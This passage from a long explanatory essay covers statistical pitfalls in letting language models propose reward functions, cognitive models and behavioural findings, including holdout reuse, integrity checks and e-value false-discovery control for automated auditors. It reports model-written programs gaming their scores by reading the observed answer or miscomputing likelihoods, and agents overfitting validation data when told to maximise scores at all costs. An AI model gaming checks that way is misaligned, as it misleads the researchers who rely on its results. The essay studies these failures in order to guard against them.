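Sapora and colleagues found cases of this. In the level SortColors, the agent must put the red ball in the right-hand room and the blue ball in the left-hand one. GRACE sometimes returned a reward for picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. On OpenTwoDoors, where the order of the doors matters, it often proposed a reward that did not depend on the order. Such rewards can go undetected when the trajectories that would expose them are rare. Suppose random play drops both balls in the wrong places once in 1,000 trajectories. Eight negative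 trajectories will almost certainly contain no such case, and there is a 61 per cent chance that the 490 or so held-out ones will contain none.

The negative examples for the phone tasks were even easier to distinguish. They came from other apps, such as Calculator, Calendar and Settings, so a function that only checked whether the Clock app was open would separate the two groups about as well as one that checked the timer. The timer reward that GRACE produced is far more specific, since it compares the digits on the screen with the time the user asked for. Separating the two groups didn't require this detail, so it must have come from the demonstrations and from what the language model already knew about timers. The detail is probably right, but the held-out score doesn't test it. The same code gives full reward as soon as the digits match, whether or not the timer is running. Only some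 users would want that, and screenshots of other apps can't show which behavior is intended.

Sapora and colleagues suggest two fixes. One is to add a relevant negative trajectory, such as one that drops the balls in the wrong rooms, but somebody has to think of the mistake first. The other is to train a new agent, the learner, on the current best reward and add everything it does to the negative set. This is cleverer because a learner rewarded for dropping the balls anywhere will drop them anywhere, which produces the near misses that random play lacks. It also supplies fresh data between rounds, as Burnham and Anderson recommend. But once the learner starts to succeed, its successes are labeled negative too. GRACE ran ten such rounds for each MuJoCo task and none for BabyAI or the phone.

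### The matching door

In OpenMatchingDoor, another of the new levels, a room contains one key and several doors of different colours, and the instruction is to open the door that matches the key. Learners trained on GRACE's reward succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for learners trained on the true reward. GRACE's held-out accuracy was nonetheless perfect on this level, as it was on the others.

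The recovered reward may be wrong. If it rewarded opening any door, a learner would pick the matching door about a third of the time in a room with three doors and a quarter of the time in a room with four. Those rates are roughly the right size, but they don't prove that the reward is wrong.

When a reward separates the recorded states well but learners do badly with it, Sapora and colleagues instead "assume that the reward signal is poorly shaped". *Shaping* means adding small rewards along the way to guide the learner. For example, one of GRACE's BabyAI rewards gives 100 for reaching the target and 1/(1 + distance) for each step before that. A learner that loiters next to the target collects 0.5 a step, or at most 50 in an episode of 100 steps, so finishing still earns more. If the bonus were 2 a step, loitering would earn 200, and the learner would have a reason not to finish.

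Bad shaping does happen. On OpenTwoDoors, a learner got stuck with an early version of the reward and solved the level after the language model reshaped it. But a lack of guidance can't explain the failure on OpenMatchingDoor, because the true reward there gives no guidance (it rewards only success) and its learners still reached 79 per cent. For bad shaping to be the cause, the recovered reward would have to contain misleading guidance. The assumption also rules out a wrong goal from the start, because it attributes every failure of this kind to the guidance. The remedy doesn't help distinguish the two faults either, because the language model rewrites the function to rise steadily along the expert's trajectories, which could repair a wrong goal as well as a bad bonus.

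Gleave and colleagues criticise judging a reward by training a learner on it. A bad result may mean that the reward is wrong or that the training failed. In GRACE's results on SortColors, for example, learners never succeeded even with the true reward, so their failure with GRACE's reward is no evidence against it. A good result can also mislead. Suppose an expert prefers A to B and B to C, but the recovered reward ranks them A, C, B. The learner correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

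Their alternative is to compare two reward functions without training anything. They first remove the kind of shaping that cannot change the best behaviour in any environment. Then they compute the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a broad sample of transitions and take √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and at most 1. This is feasible for OpenMatchingDoor because the true reward is known. A distance near zero would rule out a wrong goal, but a larger distance could come from either a wrong goal or misleading bonuses.

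When an agent's true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest clustering the rewards that different methods recover, reasoning that agreement between methods is a sign of correctness. Agreement is reasonable evidence when the methods are separate, but much weaker when one language model wrote all 300 rewards, which may agree because they paraphrase one another.

An easier test, which doesn't require the true reward, is to check what the recovered function gives a trajectory that opens the wrong door. Since GRACE's rewards are code, one can also read them, which Sapora and colleagues count as a main advantage over neural networks. But one has to read the code and not the comments. In the published reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the comments describe a "strong bonus" for negative values of the first two sensor readings, because the expert's values are usually negative.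 The code instead penalizes negative values: a reading of −1 reduces the reward by 2.5 points and a reading of +1 reduces it by 2, so the best value is zero. The search scored the code, so anyone who took the goal from the comments would have a goal that nobody had tested. Yet learners trained on GRACE's rewards for Hopper did almost as well as those trained on the true reward (2,143 points against 2,212).

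### The price of choosing on fresh data

In BabyAI, the winner was chosen using the training data, and the held-out data was used only to test it. A researcher could instead score all 300 candidates on held-out observations and choose the best, but the winner's score would again be too high. The size of this error has a simple limit, as long as nobody uses those observations to write or revise a candidate.

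Start with one fixed candidate and measure its accuracy on m independent choices. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that the measured accuracy differs from the true one by more than t is at most

2 exp(−2mt²)

With k candidates, the probability that at least one of them is off by more than t is at most the sum of the k separate probabilities, 2k exp(−2mt²). Setting this equal to d and solving for t gives

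t = √(ln(2k/d) / (2m))

So with probability at least 1 − d, all k measured accuracies lie within t of the truth. That includes the winner's, whichever candidate wins. For d = 0.05, the margins are:

| Candidates (k) | 40 choices | 400 choices | 4,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.068 | 0.021 |
| 300 | 0.343 | 0.108 | 0.034 |
| 30,000 | 0.418 | 0.132 | 0.042 |

The number of candidates has little effect on the margin because it enters only through a logarithm. With 400 choices, going from 300 to 30,000 candidates widens the margin from 0.108 to 0.132, and about 200 more choices would bring it back to 0.108. A short record is a much bigger problem. With 40 choices and 300 candidates, a candidate with a measured accuracy of 0.80 could still predict no better than a coin toss.

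These margins are also conservative. With 400 choices, the best of 300 useless candidates would typically score about 0.07 above 0.5. The bound is larger because it also covers unlucky cases. It makes no assumption about how the candidates overlap, so it still holds when some are paraphrases of others.

The observations have to be independent, and steps within one trajectory are not, so it is safer to count trajectories. The observations also have to come from the kind of situation the researcher cares about. More held-out BabyAI trajectories would measure more precisely how well a reward separates experts from random play, but they would still contain hardly any wrongly sorted balls. Likewise, two goals that agree in all familiar situations will pass or fail together on tests drawn from those situations.

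### Propose and verify

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this calculation. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the hypothesis that makes the fewest errors on the data.) In each task, a hidden rule labels strings, for example by whether the number of ones is odd or whether a 100-digit number is prime. A language model sees 100 labelled examples and writes up to five Python programs that might be the rule. A separate program then runs them on 100 validation examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The language model never sees the validation results.

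Suppose that each program it writes has probability p of having a true error rate of at most ε. If the number of tries k is at least ln(d/2)/ln(1 − p), then with probability at least 1 − d the chosen program's true error rate is at most

ε + 2√(ln(4k/d) / (2m))

This is the earlier margin with two changes. It is doubled because the winner may look better than it is while the good program looks worse. The 4 replaces a 2 because half of d now covers the risk that no good program turns up. If one proposal in ten is good, 36 tries are enough at d = 0.05. If the language model would never propose the right rule, p is zero and more tries won't help.

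With five programs and 100 validation examples, the guarantee is weak, allowing an error rate of ε + 0.35. The results were far better, and GPT-5 with tools reached 100 per cent accuracy on 10,000 new examples in 10 of the 13 tasks. A perfect validation score helps explain why the bound is so loose here. A program with an error rate of 5 per cent would get all 100 examples right only 0.6 per cent of the time, and the chance that any of five such programs would do so is at most 3 per cent.

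Accuracy stayed at 50 per cent on one rule that depends on SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose output looks random. A validation set drawn from the same source as the test data would show this failure. GRACE's wrong rewards for SortColors were harder to catch because the held-out negatives had the same gaps as the training negatives.

None of these rules is a goal, but the guarantee depends only on the number of right and wrong predictions, so it also applies to candidate goals that predict an agent's choices. The conditions are less favourable with an agent, because it makes mistakes and its log covers only the situations it met. The rules have no noise, and a researcher can label as many strings as they like.

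The experiments also involve a good deal of dredging, and it helped. When GPT-5 has tools, it writes code, runs it on the training examples and drops the ideas that fail before it submits a program. Without tools, it reached 100 per cent on only one task. In one record of its work on prime numbers, it tried rules about digits and digit sums, then remainders, and finally a standard test for primality. The count of five leaves out the discarded ideas, but this does not invalidate the guarantee, because the search used only the training examples. If the validation scores went back to the language model for another round of revision, five would be the wrong number to use in the formula.

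## Language models that write and refine theories of choice behaviour

Like someone who wants to know an agent's goal, psychologists who study choice have a record of choices and want a rule that could have produced it. They usually write the rule as a short program with a few adjustable numbers for each person, such as how quickly that person learns from a reward. Language models can now write such programs too. Most of this work concerns human choices, and the programs describe how people learn, plan and remember, not what they want. But each program gives a probability to every choice, as a candidate goal does, so the same scoring works for both and can go wrong in the same ways.

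LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, applied a related method to language models as well as people. They reconstructed the faulty rules behind the wrong answers that both gave to the same visual puzzles.

### How the searches work

*Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called GeCCo. GeCCo gives a language model a description of a task, the choices of some participants and a code template, and the model writes three programs. Ordinary optimisation software fits the programs' parameters to a second group of participants, whose data are never included in the prompts, and scores the fit. The next prompt includes the code of the best program so far and the names of the parameters already tried. After ten rounds, the best program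 is tested on a third group. Rmus and colleagues ran this search five times for each task.

The score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 log L + K ln n

Here n is the number of choices, and L and K are the likelihood and the number of fitted parameters, as in AIC. Lower is again better. BIC differs from AIC only in its penalty per parameter, which is ln n instead of 2. That is 3.9 points for 50 choices and 5.3 for 200. Like AIC, BIC has no penalty for the number of programs tried.

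GeCCo's programs did at least as well as the best published ones on all four tasks, though the difference on the planning task (432 against 437) was not statistically significant. When Rmus and colleagues removed parts of the prompt one by one, removing the feedback from earlier rounds reduced performance most. Much of the search's success therefore comes from using this feedback, the step that Burnham and Anderson warn about.

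*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes DisCo, built at the South Korean university KAIST (the KAIST system from here on). It uses an evolutionary search, like the earlier one in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025). The KAIST system keeps ten separate populations of programs, shows the language model two good programs from one population, and asks for new ones. It occasionally copies the best programs between populations and prunes parameters that duplicate each other or hardly vary between people. It fits each program to the first half of a participant's choices and computes BIC on the second half.

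### A result that depends on the test

Kwon and colleagues compared the two systems, using the same language model for both. Each system made five runs per task with 200 candidates per run. Four fifths of the participants were available to the search, and the rest served as a final test. In the memory task, people studied a list of words and then judged whether each word in a longer list was old or new. On the held-out participants, the KAIST system's five winners had BICs of 53 to 59, while GeCCo's valid winners had BICs of 803 to 864. (Two of GeCCo's five winners were invalid, for reasons explained below.)

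That gap looks strangely large, because a coin toss scores only about 69 on 50 yes-or-no answers. To reach 800, a program must typically give people's actual answers a probability below one in a thousand, so it must often be nearly certain of the wrong answer.

Kwon and colleagues point out that the evaluation matched their own system's search, which rewards programs for predicting later answers from earlier ones. GeCCo fits and scores its programs on the whole sequence. When they evaluated the same programs GeCCo's way, the order reversed:

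| Memory task, mean BIC | Fitted on first half, scored on second | Fitted and scored on whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| KAIST system | 56.0 | 89.9 |
| GeCCo, valid runs | 837.9 | 76.9 |
| Textbook model | 61.8 | 83.5 |
| Coin toss | about 69 | about 139 |

(The columns cover different numbers of answers, so only comparisons within a column make sense.)

GeCCo's programs shift a person's threshold for answering "old" after each response. They can fit a sequence closely, but the parameter values fitted to the first half were useless for the second. The KAIST system's program more crudely confines the threshold to a range that suits cautious people and excludes those who answer "old" too readily. That restriction probably helps when there are only 50 answers to fit, but on the whole sequence the program did worse than the textbook model its search started from.

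The first column matters more for predicting an agent's next choices. But the 838 is weak evidence against GeCCo's search, because the search never selected programs for predicting later answers. On the planning and learning tasks, the KAIST system led GeCCo by 6 to 10 points on the first test, and the two were nearly level on the second.

### Programs that read the answer

GeCCo's winning program was invalid in two of the five runs on each of the three tasks. Some of these invalid programs used the observed choice to predict that same choice.

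This can happen through a small mistake. One program that Kwon and colleagues reproduce contains an "optimism" bonus. It adds the bonus to the value of the action the person took on trial t, then computes the probability of each action on that same trial, so the bonus raises the probability of whatever the person did. The fitting software makes the bonus as large as it can, because a larger bonus always improves the score. If the program had used the action from trial t − 1 instead, the bonus would represent a reasonable hypothesis, that people tend to repeat their previous choice.

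Testing on held-out participants does not protect against this, because their records also contain their choices. Kwon and colleagues ran their own system on the planning task 20 times with its integrity checks and 20 times without them. Lower scores are better, and a coin toss would score 277 on the choices they used. With the checks, the winning program from every run scored between 213 and 226 on held-out participants. Without them, six scored below 200 and one scored 37, so it gave people's actual choices a typical probability above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for the valid programs. Kwon and colleagues suspect that rule violations produced the very low scores, and it is hard to see how else a program could score 37 on people it had never been fitted to.

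A program can also get a good score by calculating its own likelihood wrongly. In GeCCo, the language model writes the whole function, including the lines that turn probabilities into a likelihood. Suppose a candidate in the warehouse gave a probability of 0.9 to *both* parcels in every choice. Its likelihood would be 0.9²⁰, which is 81 times that of "deliver the most value", although it predicts nothing. In the KAIST system, the language model writes only the code for the choice probabilities, and fixed code calculates the likelihood. A goal search needs the same separation, so the proposer should have no access to the scoring code or, as in GRACE, to the labels on the data.

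This can happen even when a language model isn't trying to cheat, and it happens with newer models too. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) used three recent language models to try to speed up programs for graphics chips, and 16 of 53 apparent improvements failed to carry over to a configuration that was not used in the search.

### Four integrity checks

The KAIST system runs four checks on each program before scoring it. All four have counterparts for goals, but problems with goals are more likely to arise when they are turned into predictions. A goal such as "Deliver the most value" is written in English, so someone has to decide which parcel it favours in each choice. With hundreds of goals, a second language model, the interpreter, will usually do this.

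A program must give the same probabilities each time it runs on the same data. If it draws random numbers, its score varies from run to run, and a search that keeps the best scores will keep the lucky draws. An interpreter that samples its answers has the same problem. If a proposer submits one goal in ten wordings, it gets ten draws, and the luckiest goes to the top of the list. Averaging several interpretations of each goal would reduce the problem, as would storing the predictions and reusing them for every paraphrase.

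The probability a program assigns to each option must not depend on which option the person chose. Of the roughly 1,000 programs GeCCo generated for each task, between 69 and 149 broke this rule. For goals, the rule means that the interpreter may see the two waiting parcels but not which one the agent sent. It is easy to break by accident, because a log often records the situation and the action on the same line. An interpreter that knows what the agent did may well find that the goal favoured that action, especially if the goal is as vague as "act sensibly".

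The KAIST system tests whether predictions depend on later data. It picks random trials, corrupts everything that comes after them, and confirms that the predictions for those trials stay the same. The same test would work on an interpreter. If a later line in the warehouse log shows that the fragile parcel is still waiting, an interpreter with the full log can infer that the agent did not send it earlier. Changing the later lines should not change the earlier predictions.

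Negative indexing is ruled out because position −1 in a Python list means the last item, so a program that looks up "the previous choice" on the first trial gets the final choice of the whole record. This bug affected only one of GeCCo's roughly 3,000 programs. A goal written in English has no list positions, but a log's header may give the day's total deliveries, which also puts information from the end of the record at the beginning.

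Checks like these can also exclude legitimate hypotheses. For the memory task, the KAIST system's programs could use only whether each word was old or new, so they could not express a rule in which people adjust to their own earlier answers. An agent's past actions may also be good evidence about its next action, and the interpreter should be free to use them.

### How validation data wear out

A search can follow all of these rules and still overfit its validation data. For a fixed set of candidates, the margin of error grows only with the logarithm of their number. In GeCCo, however, the set is not fixed, because the programs in each round depend on how earlier programs scored on the same participants.

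Suppose GeCCo's loop generated goals instead, and scored each one by the share of 400 validation choices it predicted. One run would try 30 goals, three in each of ten rounds. After the first round, the loop would report to the language model which of the three goals scored best. After each later round, it would report which of four scored best, counting the previous leader. Ten rounds therefore have 3 × 4⁹, or about 786,000, possible histories, and each could end with a different winner. A guarantee has to cover all of these possible winners, which widens the margin from 0.094 to 0.147. If the language model received exact scores instead, there would be so many possible histories that this calculation would give almost no guarantee.

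Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how much reusing a holdout set can inflate the accuracy measured on it. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. An analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The analyst then built a classifier in which 500 of these attributes voted on the label. Because the labels were random, the classifier's true accuracy was 50 per cent, but it scored over 63 per cent on the holdout.

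An attribute that passes the screen is shifted in the right direction in the holdout by about 0.015 standard deviations on average, which is far too little to notice. Across 500 attributes, these shifts add up to 7.6, while the random scatter of the sum is √500, or 22.4. The vote is therefore right whenever a standard normal variable exceeds −0.34, which happens 63 per cent of the time. A goal assembled from many small clauses, each confirmed on the same validation choices, could likewise seem more accurate than it is.

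Dwork and colleagues propose a *reusable holdout*, which puts an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the data:

1. The analyst submits a candidate, and the algorithm computes its average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold (0.04 in the experiment) plus some random noise, the algorithm returns the *training* average. The analyst learns only that the candidate passed.
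3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The holdout can be reused more times because each answer reveals little about it. In the noise experiment, the analyst no longer overfitted to the holdout, and the reported accuracy was off by no more than about 0.04. When some attributes carried real information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

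Thresholdout's proven guarantee needs far more data than an agent's log is likely to contain. For 300 queries, an error of at most 0.1 and a 5 per cent risk of failure, the theorem requires about 1.5 million holdout observations, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment and say that the theoretical values are not meant for direct use. Thresholdout may well help with a few hundred choices, but it would have no useful guarantee.

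A simpler restriction is to tell the proposer only whether its latest candidate beat the previous best. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tried this with language-model agents that train machine-learning systems. On all eight of their data sets, agents with this one-bit feedback did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. The restriction also makes the possible histories few enough to count. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that revise themselves, and divides an allowance for errors among all the possible histories.

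Bertran and colleagues also found little overfitting when agents saw the full scores, even after hundreds of rounds in some cases, so the worst case in the theory is evidently not typical. But every validation set in their study had at least 5,000 examples, and in the ordinary runs the agents could not read them. When agents could read the examples and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs, the score was more than 10 per cent too good at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A goal search on 40 or 400 choices has much less data than the ordinary runs did, so it can overfit more easily.

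The simplest remedy is still a final set of choices that nobody uses until the search is over. With one finished candidate and 400 fresh choices, the margin is 0.068, no matter how many goals the proposer wrote or what feedback it received. The researcher has to set aside part of the record and use it only once, but needs no noise or budget. If the winner does badly and the researcher revises it, those choices become validation data. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) makes the same point about automated forecasting and calls a holdout a practical guardrail, not a full cure.

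### Different programs with the same predictions

A program can predict held-out data well and still give the wrong explanation, because a different program may make the same predictions. Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues count this among the main problems of automated search in *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026).

LeGris and colleagues gave a language model a correct solution program for a puzzle and one wrong answer, asked it to edit a few lines, and kept every edited program that reproduced the answer. This method found programs for about half of the human errors and for 51 to 63 per cent of the language models' errors, depending on the language model and how much reasoning it did. When the method found any program for a human error, it typically found two different ones.

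To test whether the method finds the right program, the researchers planted 148 errors with known causes. When the language model could edit up to three lines, it found a working program for all but one error. But it recovered the exact planted program in only 62 to 65 per cent of cases across the edit limits they tried. Different causes can produce the same wrong answer. For example, one puzzle requires turning single cells into squares of a new colour, and in the wrong answer the centre keeps its old colour. The solver may have recoloured only the surrounding cells on purpose, or may have forgotten to fill in the middle.

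Rmus and colleagues tested GeCCo on simulated learners whose rules they knew. Some of the learners had a built-in tendency to repeat their last choice, but GeCCo instead produced a rule in which the learner's estimates of value fade over time. If an option loses value while it goes unchosen, the learner will also tend to stay with the current one. The two rules can therefore produce similar choices, even though one describes a habit and the other a kind of forgetting.

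Jagadish and colleagues suggest using brain recordings to decide between such programs, because each program specifies internal quantities, such as an expected reward, that can be compared with neural activity. For an AI agent, the natural counterpart would be its internal activations. The alternative is to find a new situation in which the rival programs predict different behaviour. For example, the textbook model of the learning task has people learn at different rates from good and bad outcomes, whereas the KAIST system's program has them forget the value of options they have not chosen lately. If people do forget, then after the rewards change, the longer they have left the newly best option unchosen, the slower they should be to switch to it.

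## Automated auditors that report patterns in a model's behaviour

Most of the searches described so far relied on a fixed record of behaviour, and every test used up part of it. Someone studying a language model that answers prompts can collect new behaviour at any time, so they are limited by the number of queries they can run.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) studies a language model, the *auditor*, that sends prompts to another AI system, the *target*, and reports patterns in the responses. One pattern is that an image generator draws more orange cats when asked for a gentle cat than when asked for an aggressive one. These patterns are not goals, but the auditor proposes them and decides which to report, as a language model might with candidate goals, so dredging can mislead it in the same way.

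A pattern is a claim about how often a model does something for some kind of prompt. It can be false even if every example the auditor cites is real. For example, an auditor that asks a model to describe enough cats will get a few gentle orange ones, even if the model usually describes other kinds.

### Five tasks and a hundred fresh queries per claim

Madras and colleagues set five tasks, with 400 to 900 queries for each:

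- **Word Count:** for which dishes does the target write a shorter recipe in English than in French?
- **Hedging:** on which contested topics does it answer without any hedging words?
- **Cats:** which prompts lead an image generator to favour a particular coat colour?
- **Handedness:** which activities lead it to draw right-handed people more often?
- **Symmetry:** which half-drawn patterns can it complete as a mirror image, and which does it get wrong?

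They tried five auditing methods from earlier work. In *self-report*, the auditor asks the target to describe its own behaviour and sends no test prompts. *Uniform probing* spreads queries over a fixed list of categories, and *repeated-sample probing* covers fewer categories but samples each prompt several times. In *adaptive red teaming*, the auditor reads each batch of responses before writing the next prompts. The *investigator agent* also keeps a log of everything it has seen and bases its hypotheses on that log. None of the methods includes a statistical test, so the auditor chooses what to report using its own judgement or the raw rates.

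Nobody has a list of the target model's true patterns, so Madras and colleagues checked each claim by trying to replicate it. A fresh copy of the auditor, with no access to the search, received the text of the claim and instructions to try to both prove and disprove it. It wrote 100 new queries, collected the responses and computed a p-value.

The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of reported findings that are false, counting the share as zero when the auditor reports nothing. Treating every claim with a p-value above 0.05 as false can overestimate this rate, because tests often miss weak patterns that are real. If the baseline rate is 10 per cent and the true rate is 15, a test with 100 queries will miss the difference more than half the time. Madras and colleagues therefore mainly used a method by the statistician John Storey. False claims should produce p-values spread evenly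 between 0 and 1, so about half of those p-values should be above 0.5, while true claims rarely produce p-values that high. Doubling the share of all p-values above 0.5 therefore estimates the share of claims that are false.

| Method | Text: reported | Text: replicated | Text: false discovery rate | Images: reported | Images: replicated | Images: false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
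| Self-report | 7.5 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 0.67 |
| Uniform probing | 6.0 | 1.3 | 0.70 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Repeated-sample probing | 7.5 | 2.2 | 0.63 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 0.59 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 7.5 | 3.1 | 0.45 | 8.1 | 3.7 | 0.51 |
| Investigator agent | 7.5 | 4.0 | 0.27 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 0.53 |

(The counts are averages per run.)

Madras and colleagues summarise the rates as roughly 0.4 to 0.95, with individual combinations of task and method ranging from 0.08 to 1.00. Storey's estimate is somewhat too high when claims are badly wrong, because their p-values cluster near 1. For example, one claim produced by self-report was that an image generator got fewer than 90 per cent of complicated patterns right, but when tested it got 99 out of 100 right. Counting the p-values above 0.05 looks harsher but gives similar averages, 0.38 to 0.84 on the text tasks and 0.49 to 0.62 on the image tasks.

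Four of the five methods averaged exactly 7.5 claims per run on every text task. They had a maximum number of claims to return, and they seem to have returned as many as they were allowed.

The choice of language model also affected the false discovery rate, though not consistently. On Word Count, adaptive red teaming had a rate of 0.83 with a Gemini model as the auditor and 0.08 with a Claude model. The investigator agent had a lower rate with Gemini (0.19) than with Claude (0.45).

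A claim that replicates may still be weaker than it sounds. In Word Count, English recipes are rarely the shorter ones, so the test checks only whether they are shorter more than 10 per cent of the time. An auditor could correctly report a pattern for soups even if five in six soup recipes were longer in English.

### Evidence as winnings

The likelihood ratios of the 300 useless goals were e-values, which average at most 1 when the claimed effect is absent. An e-value is like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the *null hypothesis*, which says there is no effect, at odds that would be fair if it were true. Nobody can expect to profit from fair bets, so a gambler who ends up with $1,000 has either been very lucky or found a real effect.

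Betting on one of the useless goals meant staking half the money on each of its predictions at even odds. The luckiest goal turned $1 into $62 by chance alone.

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know which of many financial traders have skill. Useful p-values are hard to calculate because the traders change their strategies and all react to the same market. But a trader without skill makes no profit on average, so the product of the trader's monthly returns is an e-value.

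Researchers can multiply e-values from successive batches of queries, even if they ran the second batch only because the first looked promising. If the first batch gives an e-value of 3 and a fresh batch gives 5, the combined e-value is 15. P-values are harder to combine when one experiment depends on the result of another.

Madras and colleagues start from ordinary tests, so they convert each p-value p into an e-value with the formula

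E = κ p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes 5 and a p-value of 0.0001 becomes 50. Using 1/p would give much larger numbers, but its average under the null hypothesis is infinite, so it isn't a fair bet.

### The e-BH rule

Wang and Ramdas adapted a standard method for p-values, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, to e-values. Their version, e-BH, takes K hypotheses and a target false discovery rate α, and decides which hypotheses to report:

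1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. For each position k in the list, check whether the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(αk).
3. Find the largest k that passes, and report the top k hypotheses. If no position passes, report nothing.

With 100 hypotheses and a target of 10 per cent, the thresholds are:

| Discoveries reported | E-value that each one needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 |
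| 5 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 50 | 20 |

Suppose the six largest e-values are 600, 400, 350, 260, 210 and 90, and the rest are tiny. The rule reports the top five because the fifth value, 210, exceeds the 200 needed for five discoveries, even though 600 is too low for one discovery and 400 is too low for two. The Bonferroni correction would require an e-value of 1,000 for each hypothesis, so it would report none.

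The thresholds fall because one false entry is a smaller share of a longer list. If the rule reports R hypotheses, each false one adds 1/R to the false share. Each reported hypothesis has an e-value E of at least K/(αR), so αE/K is at least 1/R. The false share is therefore at most the sum of αE/K over all the hypotheses with no real effect. Each term in that sum averages at most α/K, and there are at most K terms, so the false share averages at most α.

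As with the average of the 300 ratios, the hypotheses need not be independent. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a short proof and a slightly stronger result. If K₀ of the K hypotheses lack a real effect, the false discovery rate is at most αK₀/K. The original procedure for p-values has no such guarantee when hypotheses depend on each other in arbitrary ways. Candidate goals overlap heavily, so e-BH suits them better.

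Converting p-values to e-values, however, raises the evidence needed for a discovery. To report one discovery out of 100, the original procedure needs a p-value of 0.001, but e-BH needs 0.00000025 if κ is 0.5. Wang and Ramdas say e-BH will typically be no more powerful than the original when the e-values come only from converted p-values. Candidate goals don't need the conversion, because a likelihood ratio is already an e-value if somebody fixed the goal and its error rate in advance. With 300 goals and a 10 per cent target, a single discovery needs an e-value of 3,000, or 33 correct predictions out of 40 in the earlier example.

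Duplicate findings can make the false discovery rate misleadingly low. If an auditor reports one true pattern in nine different wordings and one false pattern once, only 10 per cent of its findings are false, although half of its distinct patterns are. Madras and colleagues mention that diversity is also desirable but focus on the false discovery rate.

### Separate queries for proposing and testing

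Madras and colleagues applied e-BH to the five auditing methods, using half of the queries for each method's search. They divided the other half equally among the resulting claims, tested each claim on its new queries and ran e-BH on the e-values with a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent. The auditor could dredge freely in the first half because the test responses did not exist until the claims were final.

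This brought the false discovery rate down to about the target. It also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36 per cent on average, partly because each search had only half as many queries and partly because the thresholds rejected some real patterns. The investigator agent fell from 4.0 replicated patterns to 3.0 on the text tasks. Uniform probing fell from 1.3 to 0.3, and its false discovery rate on Hedging was zero only because it reported nothing there.

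Self-report still had a rate of 0.29 on Handedness. Madras and colleagues suspect that some claims were too vague to test properly. Two careful tests of a vague claim may measure different things, and correcting for the number of hypotheses can't fix that. A goal such as "be helpful" would have the same problem.

Other researchers also use one set of prompts to find differences between models and another to test them. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares two versions of a language model. One language model reads responses to some of the prompts and proposes a difference. A second scores responses to other prompts by how well they match the proposed difference, without being told which version wrote them. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) uses 1,000 prompts to find differences and another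 500 to evaluate them.

### DISCO and the number of hypotheses

The e-BH rule needs K, the number of hypotheses, in advance. An auditor rarely knows K, because clear patterns take few queries to confirm, which leaves more queries for new hypotheses. In Word Count, the auditor had 900 queries in batches of 30, enough to test 30 hypotheses with one batch each. If K were set to 30 but the auditor tested only 10 hypotheses with three batches each, the thresholds would be three times higher than necessary.

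Counting the hypotheses afterwards isn't safe either. Suppose that every hypothesis is false, and an auditor tests them one at a time and stops as soon as it can report one. With a target of 10 per cent, a single discovery after k hypotheses needs an e-value of at least 10k. In the worst case, the kth e-value is 10k with probability 1/(10k) and zero otherwise. An auditor that tests up to 100 hypotheses would then make a false report 41 per cent of the time, because it stops when a false hypothesis happens to get a high enough e-value, which keeps the count small.

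DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes) solves this by limiting what the part of the auditor that chooses hypotheses can see. Each round goes like this:

1. The *selector*, a language model with a cleared memory, picks an earlier hypothesis to test further or writes a new one. It sees the earlier hypotheses, how often the auditor has tested each one, and a rough label for the evidence: weak, moderate or strong. It never sees the target's responses.
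2. If the hypothesis is new, another copy of the language model fixes the statistical test, the baseline and the direction of the effect before any queries exist.
3. A separate call writes a batch of queries. It receives the hypothesis and a list of queries to avoid, but no responses.
4. The target responds, the test gives a p-value, and the program multiplies the resulting e-value into the running total for that hypothesis.
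5. The program freezes a hypothesis when its total reaches 50 or after three rounds, and abandons it if the total falls below 0.99.

When the queries run out, e-BH uses the number of hypotheses that the auditor actually tested. This is valid because the selector's decisions, and therefore the number of hypotheses, can depend on an e-value only through its label. Given the labels, the exact e-value of a false hypothesis is independent of how many others the auditor tested.

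Madras and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate is then at most

αA + MP

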